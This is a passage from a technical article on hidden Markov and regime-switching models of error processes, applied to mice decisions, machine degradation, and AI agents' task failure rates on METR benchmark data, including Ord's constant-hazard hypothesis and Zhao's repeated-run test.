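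The Viterbi algorithm also goes through the record step by step, but it keeps only the most likely path into each regime, whereas the forward recursion adds up all the paths. The most likely path can be misleading. After an error and seven clean steps, it is in the bad regime throughout. After an eighth clean step, it is in the good regime throughout, even at the error. This path has a probability of only 29%, and the forward–backward algorithm still gives a 69% chance that the process was in the bad regime when it made the error.

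Expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates the parameters by alternating between two operations. The expectation step runs the forward–backward algorithm with the current parameter estimates. The maximisation step treats the resulting probabilities as fractional counts and uses them to update the estimates. A regime's new error rate is its expected number of errors divided by its expected number of steps. The new $p_{ij}$ is the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected number of steps that start in $i$.

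On the three-step record, the probabilities of the bad regime are 0.719, 0.651 and 0.593, which add up to 1.96 steps. The one error has weight 0.719, so the bad regime's new error rate is $0.719/1.96 = 0.37$. The good regime's new error rate is 0.27. The same arithmetic applies to a record of a million steps, but three steps are far too few for a sensible estimate.

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum instead of the highest one. Analysts therefore run it from many starting points. Pohle and colleagues, who maximised the likelihood numerically instead of with EM, used 150 random starting points for every model they fitted.

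EM returns a single best estimate of each parameter. Bayesian sampling also shows how uncertain the estimates are, which matters when bad spells are rare and the estimate of the bad regime's error rate rests on a few errors. It requires a prior distribution for each parameter and takes more computing time than EM. *A Multi-state Markov Model to Infer the Latent Deterioration Process* (2021) uses Bayesian sampling to estimate how ships deteriorate from counts of their failures, where maintenance partly masks the deterioration.

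### Two ways for measured conditions to enter

The record often also includes conditions, such as task difficulty or server load, that may change the error rate within a regime or the chance of switching between regimes.

In a model of the error rate, each regime has its own coefficients. With a single measured condition $x_t$, a common form is

$P(\text{error} \mid S_t = i, x_t) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i + b_i x_t)}}.$

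Multiplying each regime's rate by the number of insurance policies, as Avanzi and colleagues do, is another version of the same idea.

For the chance of switching, Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, use a similar formula. They let a narwhal's chance of changing its behaviour depend on its distance from the shore. With two regimes, the chance of entering the bad one is

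$p_{GB}(x_t) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_t)}}.$

In the running example this chance is 0.01, so $\beta_0 = -4.6$. Let $x_t$ be 1 when a server is busy and 0 otherwise, and suppose that $\beta_1 = 1.5$. The chance of entering the bad regime on each busy step is then 0.043. After ten busy steps, the average error rate has risen from 0.0068 to 0.015. Ten steps after the server stops being busy, the error rate is still 0.0097, because some of the bad spells that began under load haven't ended. If the load affected only the error rate within each regime, the extra errors would stop as soon as the load did. The timing of errors after the load ends is therefore evidence of whether the load affects switching between regimes or the error rates within them.

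The chance of entering the bad regime can also depend on past outcomes. If recent errors raise that chance, the model includes the feedback that Hollnagel described for people under pressure. But a model without feedback may fit equally well when the record contains only successes and errors, as the comparison of the Gilbert–Elliott and McCullough models showed.

### Regime-switching regression and dwell times

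In economics, the best-known relative of the HMM is regime-switching regression, which Hamilton introduced in 1989 to model the growth of US output in expansions and recessions. Its simplest form is

$y_t = a_{S_t} + b_{S_t}x_t + \varepsilon_t,$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The intercept, the slope and often the amount of noise depend on the hidden regime. If $y_t$ rises steeply with $x_t$ in one regime and not at all in the other, an ordinary regression finds a moderate slope that is wrong for both. The input $x_t$ can include earlier values of $y$, so successive outcomes can be correlated even within a regime. The forward recursion works as before, with the probability density of $y_t$ given the regime and $x_t$ in place of the emission probability.

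In *Dynamic reliability and sensitivity analysis based on HMM models*, Gámiz, Navas-Gómez and colleagues (2023) use a model in which each signal depends on the hidden state and the previous signal, and they describe regime-switching models as very close to it. They apply their model to a water pump with 50 sensors that took readings every minute for five months. At that frequency, a sensor's successive readings tend to be similar even if the pump's condition has no lasting effect on them. They analyse each sensor separately to find which one tracks the pump's state with the fewest mistakes.

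Basic HMMs and Hamilton's model both have the memoryless dwell times of the Markov chain, so the most common spell length is a single step. This doesn't fit every kind of behaviour. Pohle and colleagues give the example of beaked whales, whose foraging time at the bottom of a deep dive follows a very different distribution.

A hidden semi-Markov model avoids this restriction, but its algorithms must track how long the process may have been in its current regime, which makes them much slower. An ordinary HMM can approximate the same behaviour by splitting a regime into several states with the same emission probabilities, like the stages in the models of wear. *Hidden Markov model applications* compares the two kinds of model on NASA's simulated engine failures and reports that the semi-Markov version performs better, which is unsurprising because worn parts rarely have memoryless lifetimes.

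### Mice that switch strategies

The best-known behavioural use of these methods is *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022), a study of why trained mice make mistakes even when the right answer is easy to see. Psychologists call such mistakes lapses, and rodents can make them on 10 to 20% of trials.

In the experiment, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, at a contrast between 0 and 100%, and a mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct answer, and a burst of noise and a one-second wait for a mistake. The analysis covers 37 trained mice, each with at least 3,000 trials. It uses only the first 90 trials of each of the 2,017 sessions, because after that the pattern appeared more often on one side for long blocks of trials.

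The usual model of lapses assumes that the animal ignores the pattern with a fixed probability on each trial. This is a two-regime model with no memory. Ashwood and colleagues compared it with HMMs in which regimes could persist. Within each regime, a logistic formula gives the probability of choosing the right-hand side from four inputs: the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant bias, the previous choice, and the side of the previous pattern.

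A model with three regimes predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than either the usual lapse model or a model with one regime. In most mice, the regimes were an "engaged" one, in which choices followed the pattern closely, and two others with a bias to the left or to the right. The table gives the accuracy of one example mouse and the typical dwell times across all mice:

| Regime | Accuracy, example mouse | Share of trials, example mouse | Median dwell time, all mice |
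|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 90% | 69% | 24 trials |
| Biased to one side | 60% | 15% or 16% | 13 trials (left) |
| Biased to the other side | 58% | 15% or 16% | 12 trials (right) |

The example mouse's overall accuracy was 80%, which did not match its accuracy in any single regime. In the usual model with a 20% lapse rate, a spell of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average. The mice switched regimes at least once in 83% of sessions, so the regimes don't just separate good days from bad days.

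Ashwood and colleagues compared the models' predictions on data they had not used for fitting. For the example mouse, the multi-regime model's log-likelihood per held-out trial was 0.13 bits higher than the one-regime model's and 0.09 bits higher than the lapse model's. Over 900 test trials, a gain of 0.13 bits per trial makes the data about $10^{35}$ times more probable than under the one-regime model. This is overwhelming evidence against the one-regime model, but other models might do better still.

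The gain in accuracy is more modest. Across all mice, the three-regime model predicted held-out choices with 4.2% higher accuracy than the one-regime model, which got 78% right, and 2.8% higher accuracy than the lapse model. To predict a held-out trial, the researchers used the other trials in the session, including later ones. A live monitor can't use later trials, so it would probably gain less. The log-likelihoods don't rely on later trials in this way, because the researchers computed them with the forward recursion on whole held-out sessions.

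Ashwood and colleagues also compared their three-regime model with one in which the animal's strategy drifts gradually, and the three-regime model predicted better for every mouse. They then looked at response times, which the model didn't use. The distribution of these times differed between the engaged and biased regimes in all 37 mice, and the most extreme times came in the biased ones. This is good evidence that the regimes reflect a real change in behaviour and aren't only a convenient description of the sequence of choices.

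The results varied with the task and the species. For 15 mice that judged how fast a light was flashing, the researchers chose four regimes, with an accuracy of 92% in the engaged one and 67% and 77% in the two biased ones. In the fourth, the mice tended to repeat a choice that had earned a reward. An HMM with two or three regimes beat the lapse model for 24 of 27 people who compared moving dots. The two regimes in people differed mainly in which answer the person favoured, and people were fairly engaged in both. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted two kinds of hidden-state model to rats' decisions, and both produced similar regimes, with accuracy varying from one regime to another.

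Mice are a favourable case for this method. The researchers could often assign one regime a probability close to 1, partly because every trial is informative. At the example mouse's accuracies, each correct choice lowers the odds of a biased regime relative to the engaged one by about a third. In the running example, a clean step lowers the odds of the bad regime by only 5%. The researchers also knew the correct answer and the difficulty of every trial, and records of real work often lack this information.

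### Hidden degradation in machines

Engineers use the same approach when they can't inspect a machine's condition directly. *Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode* (2012) deals with optronic equipment, which combines optics with electronics and has to cool to a very low temperature before use. A logbook records how long this takes at each start-up, and experts consider a rising cool-down time a sign of deterioration. The model has three states (stable, degraded and failed). The aim is to monitor the equipment by estimating the probability that it is degraded at each moment, given the cool-down times so far. The forward recursion computes this probability.

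Gámiz, Limnios and Segovia-García (2022), in *Hidden markov models in reliability and maintenance*, note that HMMs are still uncommon in reliability engineering. In their model, a control system sends signals that depend on the hidden state of a machine. They estimate the parameters with EM and use them to calculate the machine's reliability. The manual for their software, *Hidden Markov Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (2024), defines reliability as the probability that, up to a given time, the machine has not entered a failed state and the control system has not sent a failure signal. A false alarm therefore counts as a failure, which makes sense if an alarm stops the machine.

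The software also plans maintenance. The user divides the working states into optimal and critical ones and sets a threshold for the probability of being in a critical state. The software then calculates how often to inspect. At each inspection, an engineer repairs a failed machine, does cheaper preventive work on one in a critical state, and leaves one in an optimal state alone. A second rule uses the probability of a warning signal instead. Both rules calculate a fixed inspection interval from the model, without using signals that arrive after the machine starts. A filter could improve on this by bringing an inspection forward after a run of warnings.

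The manual includes data from 25 tests of aluminium specimens in which a crack grew from an initial length of 9 mm. Its example sorts the growth over each 2,000 load cycles into four classes and fits two hidden states to the data from one specimen. *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (2025) recommends HMMs mainly for abrupt degradation. A crack usually grows faster as it gets longer, so the two states may just divide a gradual process into a slow part and a fast part.

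### Choosing the number of regimes

EM and Bayesian sampling need the number of regimes as an input. An analyst usually fits models with one, two, three and more regimes and compares them. The analyst can't choose between them by likelihood alone, because adding a regime never lowers the maximum likelihood.

Information criteria subtract a penalty for each parameter. If $\hat L$ is the maximum likelihood, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations, the two most common are

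$\text{AIC} = -2\log \hat L + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log \hat L + k\log n,$

and the model with the lowest value wins. The Akaike criterion (AIC) aims for the best predictions of new data, while the Bayesian one (BIC) aims for the model most likely to be true. With one error rate per regime and a stationary start, a model with $K$ regimes has $K^2$ parameters, so a second regime adds three and a third adds five.

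For a record of 10,000 steps, AIC selects two regimes over one if the second raises the log-likelihood by more than 3, while BIC requires a gain of more than 13.8. With the parameters of the running example, the average gain is about 10, so AIC would usually detect the second regime and BIC would usually miss it, even though the record contains about 68 errors.

Pohle and colleagues simulated more informative data, with 100 records of 5,000 measurements each from a process with two clearly different regimes. Using BIC, they selected two regimes for every record. Using AIC, they selected two for only 37 records and more than two for the rest. When the simulated process broke one of the model's assumptions, they usually selected too many regimes with either criterion.

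Two other methods are designed to avoid unnecessary regimes directly. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) replaces the likelihood in BIC with the joint probability of the record and its most likely regime path, which favours regimes that are easy to tell apart. This is a drawback when two real regimes look similar, as resting and foraging often do in tracking data. Dupont and colleagues start with more regimes than they expect to need and maximise a log-likelihood with two penalties, one that discourages rarely visited regimes and one that merges regimes with nearly equal emission distributions. In their simulations of misspecified models, this method found the right number of regimes more often than AIC or BIC. The penalty on rare regimes needs care in reliability work, because a rarely visited regime may still be the one that matters.

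Held-out likelihood measures how well each model predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Ashwood and colleagues divided each animal's sessions into five groups, fitted the model to four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test set once. An unnecessary regime tends to fit chance patterns in the training data, which makes the model's predictions of the test data worse. The method takes more computing time than an information criterion, and according to Pohle and colleagues it hasn't been better than BIC at finding the right number of regimes.

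Bayesian comparison uses the marginal likelihood, as in the study of Indiana roads. With a prior distribution $p(\theta \mid K)$ for the parameters, it is

$P(y \mid K) = \int L(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid K)\,d\theta.$

The ratio of this quantity for two models, the Bayes factor, gives the odds between them if they were equally plausible beforehand. Models with more regimes spread their prior over more possibilities, so the average falls unless the extra regimes improve the fit substantially. The integral is hard to compute, and the result depends on the prior. BIC roughly approximates the integral for large samples, but statisticians haven't fully established that BIC works for HMMs. One reason is that if only one regime exists, a model with two identical regimes fits equally well with any transition matrix, so the data can't determine the extra parameters.

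The right number of regimes also depends on the purpose. For the mice, held-out predictions kept improving slightly with four and even five regimes, but Ashwood and colleagues settled on three because they were easier to interpret. The fourth mostly split the engaged regime into two that differed a little in bias. Someone who only wanted to forecast the next choice would have had reason to keep the extra regimes. Pohle and colleagues also distinguish interpretation from forecasting, and they advise analysts who want to interpret the regimes to use the criteria only as a guide, together with expert knowledge and checks of how well the model fits.

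## Why a fitted regime may not be real

A fitting algorithm set to find two regimes will return two, even if the process has none. The usual criteria for choosing the number of regimes only compare regime models with each other, so they don't test explanations that involve no switching. Tasks of unequal difficulty, a drifting error rate, and errors that directly cause further errors can all look like regimes. Even when the regimes are real, the fit can show too many of them if the time spent in each doesn't follow the distribution the model assumes.

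### Four rivals with the same average

Here is a version of each rival with the running example's average of about 0.0068 errors per step, in runs of 100 steps that continue after errors:

- Frailty: 90% of tasks have an error rate of 0.002 from start to finish, and 10% have a rate of 0.05.
- Drift: in every run, the error rate climbs in a straight line from 0.002 at step 1 to 0.0116 at step 100.
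- Direct dependence: the error rate is 0.034 after an error and 0.0066 after a success, and nothing earlier matters.
- Different dwell times: the process has the two regimes of the example, but every bad spell lasts exactly 11 steps.

The table shows how likely an error is at various distances after another error in the same run:

| Mechanism | 1 step later | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
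| Two regimes, as in the running example | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Frailty | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Drift | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Direct dependence | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Bad spells of exactly 11 steps | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Under frailty, an error is a sign that the task is hard, and because the task stays hard, the raised risk never fades. An analyst can check for this by shuffling the outcomes within each run many times, which keeps the number of errors but breaks up any clusters. If the errors are no closer together in the real order than in the shuffled ones, frailty is enough to explain them. Closer spacing would rule out frailty as the full explanation, but drift or direct dependence could also produce it. The runs must be longer than a typical bad spell, because a run spent entirely in the bad regime looks just like a hard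 task. Repeating each task also helps, because if the difficulty lies in the task, the same tasks should go badly every time.

Drift hardly clusters the errors, but it moves them towards the end of the run, so a plot of the error rate against the step number should reveal it. However, the average error rate also rises in a switching process that always starts in its good regime, from 0.002 at step 1 to 0.0049 at step 10 and almost 0.0068 at step 50, so the plot isn't conclusive by itself. Under switching, errors still cluster after the analyst has allowed for the step number. An HMM fitted to drifting data will often have a regime that the runs enter late and never leave. Drift is harder to rule out when its speed varies between runs, because errors then cluster in the runs that drift fastest.

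When an error directly raises the chance of another, the error rate one step later matches that under regime switching, but then drops almost to the average. The simplest safeguard is to include the previous outcome as an input to the error rate within each regime, as the model of the mice did with the previous choice, and check whether a second regime still improves the predictions. This works for an effect that lasts one step. If errors have longer-lasting effects, the record may not be enough to distinguish them from regime switching, as the McCullough model showed.

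When the model assumes the wrong form for the dwell times, the regimes are real, but the analyst may find too many. In this case the two versions agree for the first few steps and differ clearly only after about ten. Two fitted regimes with nearly the same error rate may be two stages of one regime.

### Which records identify a hidden Markov model

Some questions remain open even with unlimited data. A model's parameters are identifiable if different sets of values always give the observations different distributions, except when the sets differ only in how the regimes are labelled.

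Suppose each run yields only a pass or a fail. Runs of one length then give a single number, the pass rate, while the two-regime model has four unknowns (two error rates and two switching probabilities), even with a stationary start. Testing at every length gives the whole survival curve. In the running example, this curve is a weighted sum of two powers, so three numbers determine it (the two bases and one weight), too few to determine the model's four unknowns. Exactly the same curve arises without any switching if 99% of tasks fail at a constant rate of 0.0054 per step and 1% at a constant rate of 0.142. In both cases the failure rate among surviving runs falls, although the rate within each regime or task stays constant. A log that records the step of the first error and then stops has the same problem, because it contains no more information than the survival curve.

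If every run starts in the good regime, the failure rate among survivors rises instead of falling. Drift can also produce this rise, but a mixture of constant rates cannot.

Records that continue after an error contain much more. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that the probabilities of all patterns of three consecutive outcomes determine a two-regime model for almost all parameter values, even when each outcome is only a success or an error. Three regimes need patterns of five. For the running example, the calculation goes like this:

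1. The risk of an error is 0.0274 above average one step after an error and 0.0247 above average two steps after. The ratio of the two is the memory, 0.9.
2. Dividing 0.0274 by the memory gives 0.0305. Multiplying this by the mean error rate gives the variance of the error rate across steps, 0.000207, which measures how much the regimes differ overall.
3. The chance of a third error after two in a row, 0.0449, supplies the skewness of the error rate. This distinguishes a rare regime that is much worse from a common one that is slightly worse.

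Together with the mean, these make four equations for the four unknowns.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) gives the clearest conditions. Three consecutive observations are enough to identify the model if the transition matrix has full rank and the emission distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. With two regimes, this requires only that the present regime affects the next one and that the error rates differ. With three regimes and only two possible outcomes, the distributions can't be linearly independent, so the theorem doesn't apply. Richer observations, such as the type of error or the length of a step, can make them linearly independent. For continuous measurements, *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov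 Models* (2026) shows that runs of three or more steps are enough and needn't start from the stationary distribution, as long as every regime has some chance of coming first.

All three results take the number of regimes as known. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives an example of what can go wrong when it isn't. In the process here, the equivalent would be to split the bad regime into two states, with error rates of 0.03 and 0.07, and choose between them by a coin toss at every bad step. The outcomes would have the same distribution as before, so nobody could tell from them whether there are two regimes or three. The full-rank condition excludes this case, but that condition is an assumption.

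Identifiable parameters can still be out of reach in practice. The running example produces three errors in a row only about once in 96,000 steps. A likelihood fit uses the whole sequence and so needs fewer steps than this suggests, but it faces the same difficulty. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how fast the difficulty grows for two regimes. Let $\delta$ be the smaller of the two switching probabilities, $\epsilon$ the size of the memory and $\zeta$ the distance between the emission distributions. To estimate those distributions to within a fixed fraction of the distance between them, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows as

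$\dfrac{1}{\delta^2\,\epsilon^4\,\zeta^6}.$

Halving the gap between the error rates therefore makes the required record 64 times as long. Halving the memory makes it 16 times as long, and halving the rarer switching probability makes it 4 times as long. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so an analyst can't use it to work out how many steps to collect. Abraham and colleagues also think the data are the main cause of the poor results others had seen from expectation–maximisation in this range, in which case a better algorithm wouldn't help.

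### Why information criteria add regimes

BIC, the stricter of the two common criteria, can be relied on to exclude unnecessary regimes only if one of the candidate models is correct. Otherwise, an extra regime can improve the fit by accounting for whatever the model left out.

BIC favors adding a third regime, with its five extra parameters, only if the log-likelihood rises by more than $2.5\log n$. That is an average gain of 0.0043 per step over 5,000 steps, but only 0.0003 over 100,000. If a third regime partly corrects a fixed misfit in the model, the total gain will eventually exceed the threshold as steps accumulate, so a longer record makes a false regime more likely.

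Pohle and colleagues demonstrated this with simulations in which there were always two genuine regimes, but the data had some other feature that the fitted models ignored. The percentages are shares of 100 simulated records:

| Ignored feature | BIC chose two regimes | BIC chose more | ICL chose two regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Differences between individual animals | 79% | 21% | 96% |
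| Switching probabilities that vary with the time of day | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| Correlation between successive measurements within a regime | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Dwell times that are not memoryless | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of measurements | 30% | 70% | 58% |

The reassuring result for differences between animals may not hold for AI agents, whose tasks can differ far more. The simulated animals differed in only one regime, where their average step lengths typically varied by about 15%. Outliers can also be a problem in agents' runs if the record contains tool-call times, though not if it contains only successes and errors. In the simulations, 25 extreme values among 5,000 were enough to create a third regime in most records.

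In the simulations where dwell times did not have the form the model assumed, the fitted third regime was nearly a copy of another. The two regimes had average step lengths of 0.47 and 0.54, both close to the true value of 0.50 for one real regime. This similarity is the warning sign mentioned above, and here it correctly indicated that the third regime was not real.

ICL, which favours clearly separate regimes, did better than BIC in every misspecified case because the two regimes in these simulations were easy to tell apart.

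Pohle and colleagues fitted models with up to five regimes to real data, about 25,000 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland. BIC improved with each added regime. Two of the five regimes had average steps of only 3 and 11 metres an hour, while the collar's position error was about 10 metres. The residuals of every model also had a daily cycle that none of the models included. Unlike BIC alone, checking residuals in this way shows which patterns missing from the model an extra regime may be making up for.

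### A constant failure rate for AI agents

The best-known data on long tasks for AI agents are passes and fails. METR, a research organisation, gives agents software and reasoning tasks and records how long people take to do them. It fits a curve of success against human time and reports the "50% horizon", the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

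$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this close enough, given the noise.

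A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. It would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Ord's curve fitted roughly as well as METR's with one free parameter instead of two, but he compared them by eye and called for a formal test.

People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict success on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, because he halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) Ord noted that people might be better at correcting mistakes. He also noted that the curve combined people of different ability, which by itself makes the failure rate appear to fall. In a footnote he added that mixing easy and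 hard tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

### The case for a declining rate

In early 2026, a reanalysis of METR's data used the Weibull curve,

$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$

in which the scale $s$ sets the length of tasks an agent can manage and the shape $\kappa$ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls with $t$ if $\kappa$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the one for people was about 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, he wrote, so the better fit alone would not have persuaded him. What did was that $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model.

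The change has practical consequences. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, far below the one-seventieth that a constant rate implies. But METR's own curve, the log-logistic

$S(t) = \dfrac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$

with $h$ as the 50% horizon, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data contain too few very easy tasks to choose between them.

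The fits don't establish the claim in Ord's new title that failure rates decline "as a task goes on". Each task in the data has one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Ord had described in a 2025 footnote how such a curve could decline while the failure rate within every task stayed constant.

### Why the curve can't settle it

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned that footnote into a proof. Every log-logistic curve with $\beta \le 1$ is a mixture of constant-rate curves, and so is every Weibull curve with $\kappa \le 1$. The case $\beta = 1$ is easy to check. Let each task have its own constant failure rate $\lambda$, and let these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. Averaging over the tasks gives

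$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \dfrac{1}{1+t/h},$

which is METR's curve. Its failure rate, $1/(h+t)$, falls steadily, as component B's did, although every task's own rate is constant.

Rates within tasks could even be rising. In Zhao's more general model, an agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$

where $Z$ is the task's frailty and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes within a task, in the same way that $\kappa$ does for the fitted curve. A log-logistic curve is compatible with every $k \ge \beta$, and a Weibull curve with every $k \ge \kappa$. The spread of $Z$ makes up the difference. A fitted $\kappa$ of 0.6 therefore rules out values of $k$ below 0.6 and nothing else. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and unequal difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

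More single runs, or more tasks, would not help, since the limit applies to a perfectly measured curve.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. If two runs of a task usually end the same way, most of the variation lies between tasks, but if they often end differently, more of it is chance within each run.

Suppose that two runs of a task are independent given its frailty. The chance that both succeed is

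$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$

This is the chance that one run would succeed if the task were $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over all tasks preserves the relation. With $x = \log_2 t$, and $m_2$ for the average chance that two runs both succeed, it becomes

$m_2(x) = S(x + 1/k).$

The two-run curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$ doublings of task length. The shift is exactly one doubling if the failure rate is constant, smaller if the rate rises and larger if it falls.

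For example, on a log-logistic curve with $\beta = 0.8$, a single run succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of length $h$. The chance that two runs both succeed is 33% if $k = 0.8$, 36% if $k = 1$ and 43% if $k = 2$, even though the single-run curve is the same in all three cases.

The direction of the test doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Zhao shows that if the average failure rate over a whole task never rises with the task's length, the shift is at least one at every point. A shift clearly below one is therefore evidence against a constant or falling rate, but not evidence that the rate rises everywhere.

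### METR's runs, analysed in pairs

Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. No model's 95% interval for $1/k$ lay entirely above one in any of the main analyses. So the test did not detect a falling rate within tasks, although Zhao stresses that this doesn't rule one out.

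For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below one:

| Runs and tasks compared | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

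In the earlier release, the estimates from different batches ranged from 0.24 to 0.43. That corresponds to $k$ between 2.3 and 4.1, a steeply rising failure rate. For two of these five models, o3 and GPT-5, the single-run curve already indicated a rising failure rate, with $\beta$ estimated slightly above 1.

The later release is much weaker evidence. When its tasks are split into those with measured human times and those with estimated ones, the result disappears in both groups. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible models, the median of $1/k$ is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. These medians cover somewhat different sets of models, but mixing the two kinds of task may still have produced part of the apparent rise.

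Zhao lists the assumptions behind these results and says that the data can't verify them. The main ones are:

- Runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty. A server fault that affects several runs at once would make them agree more often and make the failure rate seem to rise. Comparing different batches removes only faults confined to one batch. For the earlier release's top models, a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 would be needed to bring the estimates up to one.
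- The frailty $Z$ has the same distribution at every task length. METR drew its tasks from three benchmarks with different typical lengths, so this is doubtful for the full set. But using only one of them, HCAST, left the counts for all pairs unchanged, at 5 of 5 and 9 of 10.
- METR's choice of which tasks to rerun didn't favour particular combinations of length and difficulty. In one of Zhao's examples, such a choice moves the estimate from 1 to 1.73.
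- The success curve is log-logistic. A version without this assumption gave intervals too wide to be informative.
- A task that takes a person $t$ minutes is like the first $t$ minutes of a longer one. Without this "prefix assumption", $k$ doesn't describe what happens during a task.

Random error in the human times would mostly work in the other direction and hide a rising rate.

If the prefix assumption holds, a $k$ above 1 means that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, for instance because errors compound. Otherwise, it could mean that a task taking people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, with no change in the failure rate during the run. Zhao leaves this open and suggests running the same tasks repeatedly at several lengths. The reanalysis therefore removes the support for failure rates that decline within tasks, but doesn't show that they rise.

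It also can't reveal regimes. Suppose the first error in the running example is fatal, every task is equally hard, and steps are used in place of human minutes. At 100 steps, the shift between the two curves would be 0.97 if runs start in the good regime and 1.01 if they start from the stationary distribution. Either value would look like the result of a constant failure rate, even though the error rate jumps by a factor of 25 whenever the process enters its bad regime.

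## Markov chains fitted to the visible steps of AI agents

A pass or fail for a whole run can't reveal regimes, but agents also leave a record of every step, called a trajectory. It usually contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls with their arguments, the results, and whether the run succeeded. If a step limit ends the run before it succeeds or fails, the outcome is censored. The simplest model of a trajectory is a Markov chain whose states are types of visible step, so the analyst doesn't have to infer a hidden state.

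### Turning a log into states

To fit the chain, an analyst first has to reduce each step to one of a few labels. Suppose a coding agent searches for a function, opens a file, edits it and runs the tests, which fail. It then edits the file again, runs the tests successfully and submits its work. Here are four ways to code those seven steps:

| Coding | The seven steps | What the coding loses |
|---|---|---|
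| Tool type | search, open, edit, test, edit, test, submit | Whether a step worked, and which file the agent edited |
| Error code | ok, ok, ok, error, ok, ok, ok | What the agent was doing |
| Retry flag | new, new, new, new, repeat, repeat, new | Whether the repetition was a sensible correction or a loop |
| Clusters of text embeddings | A, A, B, C, B, C, D | A fixed meaning for each label |

(A text embedding turns a message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages get similar lists. The clusters may still sort steps by topic or wording instead of by what the agent did.)

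Error codes are a poor measure of the agent's mistakes. The failed test above counts as an error even though it gave useful information, and the faulty edit that caused it ran without one. Combining the codings keeps more information but leaves less data for estimating each probability. A chain with $m$ working states and two outcomes has $m(m+1)$ free probabilities. With seven tool types as the working states, there are 56, but splitting each type by error and retry gives 28 states and 812 probabilities.

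### How TraceToChain fits a chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a procedure that turns agents' runs into a Markov chain with two absorbing states, success and failure, which a run never leaves. It works like this:

1. Describe each step as a vector, using either fixed rules (tool type, retry flag, error code) or a text embedding.
2. Group the vectors with Ward's method, which starts with one cluster per step and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The number of clusters $m$ is the one with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the next nearest.
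3. Count how often a step in cluster $i$ leads to one in cluster $j$ ($c_{ij}$), to success or to failure. Let $c_i$ be the total for cluster $i$.
4. Add 1 to every count, which prevents estimates of zero, and divide:

$\hat Q_{ij} = \dfrac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$

The chances of moving to success and to failure have the same form. A run that reached its step limit contributes only the moves before that point.

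Adding 1 to each count makes the estimated chance of failure too high when failures are rare. If there are five clusters and the true chance of failing from one of them is 0.001 per step, the expected estimate after 100 visits to that cluster is $1.1/107$, or about 0.01, which is ten times the true value.

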